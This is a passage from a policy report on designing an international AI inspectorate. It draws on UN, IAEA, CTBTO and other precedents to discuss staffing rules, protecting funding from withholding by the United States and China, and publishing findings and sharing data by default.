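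The plan would have limited what the two governments gained, because their citizens would have been a minority of the political officials and would have worked under the Secretary-General. In 1945 the founders of the UN had rejected some governments' proposal that member states elect the deputies. That arrangement would have been more dangerous, because the deputies would have answered to the bodies that elected them.

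### Which posts matter in an inspectorate

Some senior posts would give a government little control over findings. An American who ran training courses for developing countries could not influence the handling of suspicious power readings from an American data centre, but officials in five other places could.

The director of inspections decides which team visits the site and how soon. The director of information analysis decides whether the readings look like a training run or a faulty meter, and sees the information other governments have shared about the site. The legal adviser can argue that the treaty does not cover this kind of computing, or that the readings are a company's trade secret. The budget director can say there is no money for a second visit. The office that clears reports can soften the wording or hold the text back for another review.

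An institution's leaders can change its findings at the last stage before publication. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported to the World Bank's board that staff had altered China's data in the 2018 edition of *Doing Business*, the bank's annual ranking of countries' business rules. It found that they did so under pressure from the bank's leaders, who were then seeking more capital from member states. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings about her role, and the board of the IMF, which she led by 2021, later expressed confidence in her. She is Bulgarian, and the bank's president at the time was American, so keeping Chinese citizens out of senior posts would not have prevented the changes.

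At the IAEA, several deputy directors-general have succeeded someone from their own country. Mary Alice Hayward and then Margaret Doane, both Americans, ran the management department, which handles the budget. Two Russians in a row, Alexander Bychkov and Mikhail Chudakov, ran nuclear energy, and two Chinese officials, Yang Dazhu and Liu Hua, ran technical cooperation. By contrast, the safeguards department, which carries out the inspections, was led from 1999 by two Belgians, two Finns and an Italian. The United States, Russia and China thus accepted other senior posts while Europeans from smaller powers ran the inspections. But all three European countries are friendly to the United States, so China might not accept a similar arrangement in an AI inspectorate.

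Senior officials may also end up running the UN. ABC News reports that some diplomats think an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker if there is no new Secretary-General by January. Several of the possible caretakers hold reserved posts.

### Who gets the senior UN posts

The UN's yearbooks for 1947 to 2007 list about 80 of its most senior officials each year, so researchers can compare each country's share of these posts with its population, wealth and other characteristics. Americans held over 30% of the posts in the early years, but their share fell until about 1980. China averaged only 1% over the whole period, while Sweden averaged 4.3% from 1950.

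The number of embassies a country ran was the most reliable predictor of its success in winning senior UN posts. When its share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of these posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points, or about half a post. This relationship holds after allowing for wealth, military spending and foreign aid. It does not prove that having more embassies helps a country win posts, since a government that takes diplomacy seriously may both run more embassies and try harder to win posts.

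*Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (Carver, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the UN's Western group, with 15% of the member states, received almost 48% of senior appointments from 1995 to 2022. Reserved senior posts persisted even as the lower-level staff of 35 UN bodies became more representative of the world's population between 1997 and 2015.

Governments also value some jobs more than others. *Leadership Selection in United Nations Peacekeeping* examined more than 200 civilian and military leaders of 24 missions from 1990 to 2017. It describes a Secretariat trying to satisfy powerful states, reward states that contribute to its work and find people with the right skills. An AI inspectorate would face the same conflict between these aims, because few people could run its analysis division well.

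China has worked hard to catch up, and between 2019 and 2021 its citizens led four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies. In 2020 the United States appointed an envoy to counter Chinese influence in the UN system, and supported a Singaporean who beat a Chinese candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization. In 2022 an American was elected to succeed a Chinese official as head of the International Telecommunication Union. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that elections there had become increasingly contentious.

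These contests were for elected posts, where other states could see the campaign and vote against it. In an AI inspectorate, the two governments would probably put similar effort into filling the appointed posts below the head, though they might not send their best people. Among more than 1,600 senior UN appointments from 1950 to 2022, powerful states with populist governments were significantly more likely to place under-qualified citizens. An under-qualified director of analysis could damage the inspectorate even if they were loyal to it.

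### Do officials favour their own country?

Favouritism is harder to measure than nationality, and the clearest estimates concern money. When a country's citizen served as the European Union's agriculture commissioner, that country's share of the EU budget was about one percentage point higher on average, worth some €850 million a year. Because a commissioner has wide discretion over spending, this finding is a reason for caution mainly about an inspection director's discretionary decisions, such as which site to visit first. It gives less reason for concern about measurements, since the director cannot change what a sealed meter records.

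Some officials have been open about their loyalty to their home governments. Wu Hongbo of China led the UN's economic and social affairs department until 2017. He later said on Chinese state television that he had ordered the removal of Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist, from a UN meeting, and that he had to defend China's interests where its sovereignty was concerned. His case shows that the holder of a reserved post can have someone removed from a meeting without any vote, though one case is not evidence of how other Chinese officials behave.

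Officials may also pass on information. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee estimated that a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. The estimate came from a rival government, but the Soviet Union did treat its citizens there as its own staff. It could still misjudge them, as it did Arkady Shevchenko, who ran Arkadev's old department from 1973 and secretly gave information to the CIA before he defected in 1978.

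The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991, is the closest comparison. It relied heavily on secondment, in which a government lends an official who expects to return to its service, and many of its inspectors stayed on their governments' payrolls. Its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, had come from the US State Department. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence officers had used the commission's equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. The reports helped discredit UNSCOM, and the Security Council replaced it that December. The new commission, under Hans Blix of Sweden, hired its inspectors as UN employees.

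An AI inspectorate would have even more to leak than UNSCOM, whose inspectors could learn about the weapons and defences of one defeated country. A Chinese or American director of analysis could see how the other country's best AI systems work.

### The case for leaving a power its post

Reserving senior posts for a powerful state's citizens may help to keep that state in an organisation. An American director or co-head could reassure Washington, and a director might also get visas and documents faster than an outsider. The United States and China also have many of the world's AI experts, so banning their citizens from every senior post would exclude many qualified candidates.

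Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, has described a donor government that wanted to give more money but asked for three jobs in return, according to Envoy. An inspectorate that refused every such request might receive less funding.

The UN's experience only modestly supports this argument. Americans have held the political affairs post since 2007 and the top jobs at UNICEF and the World Food Programme for much longer, yet the Trump administration has cut UN funding severely. Nobody can know whether it would have cut more without those posts. An appointment that reassures Washington may also alarm Beijing, particularly if the post gives an American access to Chinese secrets.

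Promising posts to powerful countries also makes the organisation harder to change. 1 for 8 Billion's *New Report Reveals Backroom Deals between Former Candidates and Powerful Countries* warns that a Secretary-General who has promised jobs to the permanent members will have little room for reform. This would be a serious problem for an AI inspectorate, because methods in AI change quickly. If China had an informal claim to the division that tracks chips, the head might hesitate to merge it with another, even after chip tracking had become less useful.

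The strongest reason for a reserved post is therefore reassurance, but the two advisory deputies described earlier could already provide that. Other Americans and Chinese could lead divisions for training, research or technical help, which would give their governments some status but little control over findings.

### Rules that could loosen a state's hold

Open competition is the simplest remedy. The inspectorate would advertise every senior post, and a panel of outside experts would give the head a shortlist of three. The UN has advertised some senior vacancies, but the NYU study calls its practice highly inconsistent. Advertising alone also achieves little if the head has already promised the job. A panel would make such promises less valuable, because a candidate for head could not guarantee that a government's favourite would reach the shortlist.

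Candidates could also swear not to trade senior posts for a government's support. Four of the six people running for UN Secretary-General in June 2026 had pledged to protect their independence in senior appointments. Rafael Grossi had not, though he called the principles behind the pledge "common sense". Such a pledge is hard to enforce, since only the candidate and one government may know about a deal. The treaty could at least require candidates to record every meeting at which a government raised appointments.

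A ban on replacing a senior official with someone from the same country would target the custom directly, but the UN has tried one and failed. In 1980 the General Assembly declared that no post should belong exclusively to any state. In 1992 it added that "as a general rule" no official in a senior post should have a successor from the same country. From 2003 to 2007 it asked the Secretary-General to report back. Carver and colleagues count more than 15 resolutions against the practice since 1980, but later versions were weaker. In 2021 the Assembly praised the Secretary-General's efforts and mentioned the ban only by citing older resolutions.

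The General Assembly left senior appointments to the Secretary-General's discretion and attached no penalty to breaking the rotation rule. An AI treaty could make a prohibited appointment void and let any member challenge it before a tribunal. It would also have to prevent evasion. Russians, for example, have alternated between the top jobs at the UN's Geneva and Vienna offices, so each change looked like rotation while Russia kept one of the two. This would be harder if the treaty grouped similar posts and made a country that had held one wait two full terms before holding any post in the group again. The United States or China could still ask an ally to hold a post during the wait.

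Rotating directors between divisions every few years would move them before they could fill a division with loyal staff, but it would suit managers better than specialists. A lawyer put in charge of information analysis might depend entirely on subordinates to interpret the meter readings, and one of them might then become more influential than the director. It would be safer to rotate inspectors between countries and leave technical directors in place for one fixed term.

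Fixed terms would also let the inspectorate stagger its vacancies. If six directors each served six years and one post became vacant every year, a new head would have one post to fill in the first year instead of six. But the head would have to work with directors chosen by a predecessor, which might slow a badly needed change. As with the head, a ban on renewal would remove one source of pressure on directors but not the hope of a job afterwards. The treaty should therefore forbid secondment and extra pay from governments for anyone who handles findings, and require a waiting period before any of these staff can work for an inspected government or company.

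Two-nationality sign-off requires two officials from different countries to approve a finding. Its effect depends on what happens when one refuses. Suppose the inspectorate draws two analysts by lot from 50, and a government can influence ten of them. If both must sign, there is a 36% chance that the government can influence at least one of the pair and so block the finding. If one signature is enough, the government needs to influence both, and the chance falls to about 4%. If the United States and China could each influence ten analysts and wanted the same finding stopped, the chance would be about 64% when both must sign and 16% when one signature is enough.

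If one analyst's signature is enough to issue a finding, a government that controls one analyst could push through a false accusation. The inspectorate could reduce this danger by sending the raw measurements and the second analyst's objection along with the finding. It should not require both an American and a Chinese signature, because that would recreate, at a lower level, the veto that two co-heads would have.

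The narrowest rule would bar American and Chinese citizens from any post that can stop, change or delay a finding. It would cover the directors of inspections and analysis, the legal adviser, the budget director and the office that clears reports, as well as anyone who fills in for them. The inspectorate could still employ American and Chinese experts in most other jobs. The example of the IAEA's safeguards department suggests that great powers can tolerate a similar arrangement, though no written rule bars their citizens from heading the department.

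Citizenship is only a rough guide to loyalty, as the *Doing Business* case shows. An official from a third country may want a job in Washington, or money from Beijing for the organisation. The rule would work better if the clearing office also had to save every draft, record who changed it and explain any delay to the head and an outside auditor.

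## Funding that a dominant contributor cannot cut off

A government that cannot dismiss the head, fill key posts or edit reports can still stop an investigation by withholding the money for it. If the United States and China together paid nearly half the budget, either could do serious damage without winning a vote.

Besides assessed contributions, international organisations receive voluntary ones, which donors can give or refuse as they like (Congressional Research Service, *United Nations Issues*, 2026). A voluntary contribution is earmarked if the donor restricts it to a named purpose. An inspectorate that relied on earmarked money might have plenty for inspecting Chinese data centres and nothing for American ones.

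States also have several ways of not paying. A state may pay its assessed contribution in full but late, withhold it by refusing or delaying payment to gain influence, or withdraw from the organisation and owe nothing for later years. Outsiders often can't tell late payment from withholding, because a government need not explain why it has not paid.

### American arrears and Chinese delays at the UN

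The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, of which the United States must pay 22% and China 20%. The United States paid nothing to the regular budget in 2025 and about $160 million in February 2026, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*. In September it paid another $725 million, plus $102 million for peacekeeping (The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026)). At the end of the month, it still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping.

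Part of this debt arises because the United States pays some dues a year late, a practice that an earlier Congressional Research Service paper traces to withholding under President Reagan. In 1994 Congress also capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25%. The UN currently charges about 26%, so the debt grows every year even when Congress pays the full 25%.

Another part of the unpaid US money is withheld to punish particular UN activities. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reports $153.4 million in these "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council. The administration uses the rest to bargain. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June 2026 that it would keep using the unpaid fees "as leverage" for reform, according to PassBlue's *The UN Chief's Plan to Ease the Organization's Cash Crunch*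 (2026). In April it had made payment conditional on cost cuts and on changes to counter China's influence at the UN (GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome*). An AI inspectorate could expect similar conditions, including one on its chief analyst's nationality.

China pays in full, but it has often paid very late. Tibetan Review's *China seeks greater influence at UN, but increasingly behind in its dues* (2025) cites a Financial Times analysis that found the delay grew from two months in 2021 to ten months in 2024. China finished paying its 2024 dues on December 27. UN rules then required the UN to return unspent money to its members after the year ended, so the payment was almost useless, as NDTV's *UN Rights Work Facing Existential Threat Amid Budget Cuts* points out. China has not explained the delays, which have since shortened. It paid its 2025 dues by October 29, according to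 Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), and its 2026 dues by September.

The refund rule also made American non-payment more damaging, because the UN had to credit members with money it had never received. In 2026 it had to return $300 million, nearly a tenth of its regular budget (Human Rights Watch's *UN Financial Crisis Threatens to Halt Human Rights Work* (2026)). On June 30 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only unspent money it holds. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the old rule would have required the organization to return another $420 million in January 2027. He described the change as a stopgap in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). An AI treaty could let the inspectorate keep late payments and spend them the following year.

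*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on January 1, 2026. A smaller but more relevant example for an inspectorate is the investigation of war crimes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that the Human Rights Council had ordered. In the autumn of 2025 it had still not begun because there was no money for it (JusticeInfo's *UN rights work facing 'existential threat' amid targeted cuts*). The governments that had failed to pay held up the investigation without having to vote against it or defend its suspects.

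ISHR's *How States try to defund human rights at the UN* finds that China and Russia led efforts in the budget talks to cut money for human rights investigations, while unpaid American dues worsened the shortage. ISHR campaigns for human rights, but it drew on interviews with diplomats and officials as well as budget data from 2019 to 2024. Washington and Beijing had different aims, and the investigators lost money without the two needing to coordinate.

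### Leaving altogether, or refusing to fund inspections

The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. It had given about $1.3 billion across 2022 and 2023, roughly 18% of the organisation's funds, most of it voluntary. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion before the departure took effect, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026.

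When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, Congress reserved the country's right to leave on a year's notice, provided that it paid what it owed for the current year. The Trump administration gave the notice but left about $260 million in dues unpaid. An AI treaty could also require a departing state to settle its debts, but the inspectorate would have trouble collecting from a great power that had already left.

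A state can also stay in an organization but refuse to pay for one of its activities. The test-ban treaty's Preparatory Commission runs a monitoring network and trains people for on-site inspections. In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush said it would keep paying for the network but not for the inspection work, and American experts stopped taking part. The inspection work continued without them, including a large field exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008. They returned in 2009 under President Obama.

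This refusal did not block a finding, because inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. A similar refusal could do much more harm in an AI inspectorate. The United States might pay for a worldwide chip register, which would help it track Chinese purchases, but refuse to pay for visits to data centres. To prevent this, the AI treaty could require the inspectorate to put all assessed contributions into a single fund and ignore any conditions attached to them. If the United States paid only 80% of its share, the head would decide which spending to cut to cover the missing 20%.

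### A $200 million inspectorate

Suppose an AI inspectorate needs $200 million a year, which is more than the OPCW spends and less than the IAEA does. Suppose also that the United States pays 25% ($50 million) and China 20% ($40 million). If both stopped paying, the inspectorate would lose $90 million a year, and a reserve of $180 million would replace this money for two years. If only the United States stopped, the reserve would last more than three and a half years.

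Two years of reserves is enough to outlast a dispute over one finding but not a hostile American president's full term. Covering four years would take $200 million if only the United States stopped paying, and $360 million if China did too.

The inspectorate would also have to build the reserve before needing it. A 10% surcharge on all contributions would raise $20 million a year and take nine years to reach $180 million. Requiring the full reserve before the treaty enters into force would be safer, because that is when the two powers most want the agreement.

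The head should be able to draw on the reserve automatically once a contribution is, for example, 60 days overdue. If releasing the money took a Board decision, the two powers could stop paying and then vote to keep the reserve closed, since they and their allies have 20 votes on the 35-seat Board from the voting examples. Automatic access would also deal with Chinese-style delays, since the late payment would refill the reserve when it arrived.

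### Lower ceilings on each state's share

If the treaty capped each power's share at 10%, a joint refusal to pay would cost the inspectorate $40 million a year instead of $90 million, and the $180 million reserve would cover the shortfall for four and a half years. The other members would have to pay $160 million a year instead of $110 million, an increase of about 45%.

The UN already has a ceiling, though a much higher one. The American share was nearly 40% in the organisation's early years and has been 22% since 2001 (Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*). Congress secured the last reduction by refusing to pay most of a large debt to the UN until other members accepted a smaller American share, which they did in December 2000. Those members had already fixed their budgets for 2001, so the American media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover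 the difference.

The UN ceiling has not prevented dependence on a few contributors. China's share has risen from about 1% in 2000 to 20%, just below the limit. In 1985 Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested a ceiling of 10%, but governments did not adopt it. It would have kept the United States and China much further from dominance.

A low cap can also shift the burden to states that depend on the United States or China. Under the UN's current scale, Japan pays 6.9% and Germany 5.6%. If the United States and China paid 10% each and everyone else's share rose in proportion, Japan would pay about 9.5% and Germany 7.7%. These two American allies would supply more than a sixth of the budget, and the cap would protect the inspectorate only if they kept paying when the United States did not.

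Poorer members could reasonably object to subsidising checks on some of the world's richest companies, since most inspections would take place in the United States and China. The MIRI draft avoids this by having only the two powers pay at first, but either can then cut off funding. A compromise would cap the two powers' share of the core budget and charge the inspected companies for part of the cost.

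### Paying years in advance

Governments could also pay before the money is needed. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation, set up in 2006, comes close to this. Donor governments sign legally binding promises to pay over as many as 20 years, and their successors still owe the money even if they oppose funding vaccines. The facility sells bonds against those promises to raise money for vaccines immediately.

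The United States is not a donor to the facility. Its government can normally spend only what Congress has approved, so a promise about future years is weak unless Congress provides all the money at the start. In 2024 the United States made an ordinary pledge of about $1.6 billion over five years to Gavi, the vaccine alliance that the facility supports. A year later the new administration said it would stop contributing.

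For an AI inspectorate, each power could pay four years' contributions when the treaty began and another year's contribution annually after that. The head would then always hold four years of contributions from each, $200 million from the United States and $160 million from China. The total equals the $360 million reserve, but the two powers would supply all of it, in proportion to the damage each could do by stopping its payments. They might resist this, although the sums are tiny compared with their national budgets.

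Borrowing is a worse substitute. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for the UN operation in the Congo, which cost $120 million in 1961 alone. U Thant got the General Assembly to approve a $200 million bond issue and sold $154.7 million of it. According to *U Thant*, some countries then deducted their share of the cost of servicing the bonds from their regular dues.

### Living on an endowment

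The inspectorate could invest an endowment and spend only the returns. At a 4% annual return, $5 billion would produce $200 million a year. The United States and China could then stop paying without affecting the budget.

This figure is optimistic because it ignores inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year and the inspectorate spends the whole 4% return, the fund slowly loses purchasing power. To keep pace with inflation, the inspectorate could spend only 2% a year and would need a $10 billion fund.

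The United Nations University in Tokyo was designed to work this way. Japan pledged $100 million to its endowment in the 1970s, and the university takes nothing from the UN's regular budget. But the investment income has never covered everything, so the university also seeks money from governments and foundations for particular projects. An inspectorate with too small an endowment would also have to seek outside money, probably including from the states it inspects.

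A partial endowment would still help. A $2.5 billion fund paying out 4% a year could cover half the budget, leaving members to pay the other $100 million. The table shows the effect of combining this with a cap.

| Arrangement | Lost each year if both powers stop paying | How long a $180 million reserve would last |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of 25% and 20% | $90 million | 2 years |
| Both shares capped at 10% | $40 million | 4.5 years |
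| Endowment pays half; shares of 25% and 20% of the rest | $45 million | 4 years |
| Endowment pays half; both shares capped at 10% of the rest | $20 million | 9 years |

If the inspectorate kept its fund in American banks or government bonds, the United States could freeze the money under the same kind of order it has used against officials of the International Criminal Court. Chinese banks would carry a similar risk. The inspectorate could reduce the danger by spreading the fund among several other countries, in banks that do little American business.

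A fully endowed inspectorate would raise another problem because its members could no longer discipline it by cutting its budget. American officials defend withholding UN dues as a way to discipline the organization, and it has produced some results, including the lower ceiling on dues adopted in 2000. But an inspected state can also withhold money to punish an honest report. It would be better for the members to approve the budget and for independent auditors to check the spending, with no state able to stop its payments in the meantime.

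### Charging the companies

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gets more than 90% of its income from fees, mostly for international patent applications, and only a few per cent from its member states. Thousands of companies pay these fees because they want patents, so none can threaten the budget alone. The United States and China still fought over the choice of WIPO's head in 2020, but neither could have seriously reduced its income by withholding dues.

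An AI inspectorate could charge for registering data centres or approving training runs. With 1,000 declared sites, $200,000 from each would cover the budget. The payments would have to be compulsory, because operators do not seek inspection the way inventors seek patents. Fees for approvals would also give the inspectorate a financial reason to approve more training runs. A flat annual fee for each declared site would avoid this, though it would make hiding a site slightly more attractive.

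A levy is a charge on an industry's production or sales, whether or not a company receives anything in return. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by six countries in the early 1950s, is the best example of an international body that collected one. Its executive, the High Authority, could charge coal and steel companies up to 1% of the average value of their output, and needed its member governments' approval only to charge more. The rate began at 0.3% in January 1953 and reached 0.9% that summer. The High Authority billed the companies directly, could add up to 5% for each quarter a payment was late, and could have national courts enforce the debt.

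This system lasted until the late 1990s. But the six governments were partners that had accepted a common court, and none of them was inspecting a military rival. If an American court had to enforce a levy on an American company over the president's objection, the outcome would be much less certain.

The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers have a wider membership. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year in a member state must contribute, and the funds bill it directly. The funds rely on governments to report which companies received the oil, and some governments have failed to do so for years. A state can therefore shield its companies by not reporting. The United States never joined and runs its own fund, while China has joined only for Hong Kong. Unlike the oil funds, an AI inspectorate could not work without these two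 countries.

### A levy on AI chips

Chips are the easiest thing to charge for, because a few companies sell them for very large sums. Nvidia alone sold roughly $190 billion of data-centre products in the financial year that ended in January 2026. A levy of about 0.1% on those sales would have raised $200 million. On an H100 chip costing about $31,000, the levy would be about $33. If other sellers paid too, the rate could be lower.

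The same levy at 0.5% would raise $950 million a year, enough to build a $5 billion endowment in a little over five years if sales stayed the same. The inspectorate would depend on the chip companies only during those years.

Collecting the money would be harder than setting the rate. Nvidia and most of its main competitors are American, and Huawei, the leading Chinese seller, is subject to Chinese government control. If each government collected the levy and passed it on, the levy would in practice be an assessed contribution that the government could withhold. If the inspectorate billed the companies directly, the US government could still forbid the American ones to pay.

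In that case, the levy might leave the inspectorate more dependent on the United States than ordinary dues would. If American companies made 80% of all taxable sales, an order from Washington would cost the inspectorate $160 million a year, compared with $50 million under the 25% share. A chip levy would be safer as one of several funding sources than as the only one.

Other collection points have their own difficulties:

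- TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, is in Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would be unlikely to accept its authorities as the treaty's tax collectors.
- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A levy of around half a per cent on its sales would raise $200 million, but the Netherlands has already restricted ASML's exports under American pressure.
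- Importing countries could refuse chips on which nobody had paid the levy. This would not reach chips that American companies sell to one another. If a quarter of Nvidia's sales were outside the United States and China, the rate on those sales would have to be about 0.4%.

The US government has shown that it can take a share of chip sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, and in December President Trump announced a 25% share for a more powerful chip. These rates are far above the 0.1% levy, so the companies could afford it. Persuading the government to let an outside body have the money would be harder.

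### The American campaign against the shipping charge

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been trying to create a charge of this kind. Its proposed Net-Zero Framework would set two clean-fuel standards for large ships, one stricter than the other, and tighten both every year. Owners would pay into a fund run by the IMO for ships that missed the stricter standard, and pay more for ships that missed both. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with the costs.

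Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, argue that the United States objects less to a tax on shipping than to money that its Treasury does not collect or spend. The direct cost to Americans would be small, about $15 per person a year by 2030. But few American shipowners or fuel producers would benefit from the rewards, and President Trump has promised "no global taxes" while he is in office.

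In April 2025, American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that supported the framework. Sixty-three delegations approved it anyway. When the members met to adopt it in October, the United States threatened supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia then moved to postpone the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49.

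Adoption would have needed a two-thirds majority, but postponement needed only a simple one. The opponents therefore didn't have to vote the charge down, which would have been more visible. An AI treaty should not let a simple majority of the Board postpone a decision on the inspectorate's income if changing that income takes a two-thirds majority.

The framework survived a round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). In November nine shipping associations urged governments to agree on global rules, because uncertainty was discouraging investment in cleaner ships (Schuler, *Shipping Industry Presses for Global IMO Climate Deal*, 2026). But in early December the members postponed the decision again, until 2027 (ABC News, *Countries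 again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). Most countries still supported the main design (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026).

The members will now work from a weaker text. One option, based on a proposal from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that companies could then earn a return for missing their targets. A similar compromise on AI might let Nvidia or OpenAI pay for monitoring projects they chose themselves, and the inspectorate could lose control of the spending even if the total stayed the same.

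China supports the framework, so the charge has stalled without joint pressure from the United States and China. It is hard to say how much the American threats contributed, since the oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the charge. The comparison is also imperfect because the shipping charge is meant to change how an industry works and would raise far more than an inspectorate needs. Since the United States would have to consent to an AI treaty anyway, negotiators should write the levy into it from the start rather than leave it for the members to adopt later, as the IMO did.

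### Taking away a debtor's vote

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years. A government can therefore withhold a great deal and keep its vote by paying just enough to stay below that threshold. In September 2025 the United States owed about $3.9 billion, which casquebleu calculated in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* was not quite enough for it to lose its vote for 2026. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters in August 2026 that the United States would probably lose its vote in January unless it paid more than the $725 million it was then planning to pay.

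Governments have also declined to enforce Article 19, the UN rule that takes away a member's vote over unpaid dues, against great powers. By 1964 the Soviet Union and France owed enough for the Congo operation to risk losing their votes, and members of the US Congress wanted the UN to enforce the rule. The General Assembly avoided the problem by holding no votes that session, and members later agreed not to count peacekeeping arrears. The United States gave way, but kept in mind that it too could later withhold its dues.

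UNESCO did enforce its rule. American law forbids payments to any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member, so the United States stopped paying when UNESCO did this in 2011. It lost its vote two years later and still did not pay. In 2023 it rejoined and promised to settle more than $600 million in arrears, partly because American officials worried about China's influence there, including over standards for AI. In 2025 it announced it would leave again. Losing the vote may have helped bring the United States back, but its return took a decade and a change of president.

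In the 35-seat example, the penalty would be weak. If the United States and China both lost their votes, their 18 allies would still be a majority of the other 33 members. A rich state could even benefit from the rule by paying a poorer state's arrears just before an important vote. An AI treaty could at least suspend a state's vote automatically after one year's arrears, and restore it no sooner than 90 days after the debt is paid.

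### Who replaces the missing money

When a large contributor stops paying, others may offer to fill the gap. After the United States announced its departure from the WHO, members agreed to raise their assessed contributions by 20%, and China promised $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, less than a sixth of what the United States had been giving, but it increased China's influence as American influence fell. In an AI inspectorate, such a replacement could be worse than a shortage. If China paid the American share of $50 million as well as its own $40 million, it would supply 45% of the budget, and Washington would have a good excuse to reject every finding.

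The treaty could set out in advance how to divide a missing share. Members other than the United States and China would each pay a small, fixed supplement, and none could choose to pay more. If the United States did not pay its $50 million share, these members' combined payments would rise from $110 million to $160 million, the same as under the 10% caps. They might accept this increase more readily in an emergency than permanently, particularly if the reserve covered the missing share for the first two years.

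AI companies are the other likely source of funding, since they have the money and a strong interest in the results. But a company that gave an inspectorate $50 million, or free use of its chips, could withdraw that support after an unwelcome finding. The UN's AI panel already faces this risk, because its secretariat will apparently depend on voluntary funds, including from technology companies (Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025)).

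A compulsory levy is safer than a donation because companies cannot legally stop paying it, but they keep some influence if the levy has to be renewed. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and these now fund most of its medicine reviews. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The fees have made reviews faster, which companies and many patients wanted, but critics argue that they have also made the agency too attentive to the companies it regulates.

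An AI levy should therefore have no expiry date, and the companies should have no part in setting the inspectorate's goals or methods. The treaty could ban gifts from any company that sells AI chips, runs a declared data centre or trains large models. The ban should also cover free computing and loaned staff, which would be easier to overlook than money and harder for inspectors to give up once they relied on them.

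## Publishing findings by default and giving all members the same data

Secure funding lets inspectors finish an investigation, but a government can still try to keep the result from other members and the public. Two mechanisms would make this harder. Default publication would release each finding on a fixed date unless a specified majority voted to stop it. Simultaneous distribution would send every member the same data at once, so no government could see an awkward reading first or keep it to itself.

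### Four things an inspectorate can release

Suppose the power meters at a declared American data centre record a steady 40 megawatts for 30 days, but the operator has declared no training run. Analysts turn the hourly readings, which are raw data, into a technical finding. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 40 megawatts can run about 28,000 H100 chips. If the chips were training a model at 40% of each chip's top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, they performed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the 30 days, thirty times the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training.

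Whether the United States broke the agreement is a separate judgement that may depend on what the treaty exempts. An analyst might also dissent from the finding, for example because answering customers' questions around the clock could produce a similar load.

If the inspectorate publishes its readings and its judgement in one document, a dispute over the judgement also delays the readings. Releasing each on its own schedule would be safer.

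| What | In the example | Who decides its content | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Hourly power readings | Nobody; the meters send them automatically | To all members at once |
| Technical finding | The load matches a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the operator declared none | The Secretariat | To the public on a fixed date |
| Judgement of non-compliance | The United States broke the limit | The Board | After a vote |
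| Dissenting opinion | The load may have come from serving customers | Any analyst or member state | With the text it disputes |

### How the test-ban body shares its data

The CTBTO already gives all its members the same data. In February 2026, its network had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

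According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, stations transmit their readings to Vienna within seconds, with a time stamp and a digital signature that would expose tampering on the way. Computers there work out which signals came from the same event. Members get an automatic list of events after one hour and fuller lists after four and six hours, and analysts issue a corrected bulletin within two days. Radioactive traces arrive later because the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station.

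Members can also obtain the raw readings. The treaty text in a CTBTO (2023) booklet entitles them to "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data". According to a CTBTO notice about its online services, each member may name up to 28 users, so the 187 signatories could give access to more than 5,000 people. No one votes on whether to release a reading, so a government that wanted to hide one would have to stop it at the station. The public has less access, and CTBTO's conditions let outside researchers publish their results but not the raw data.

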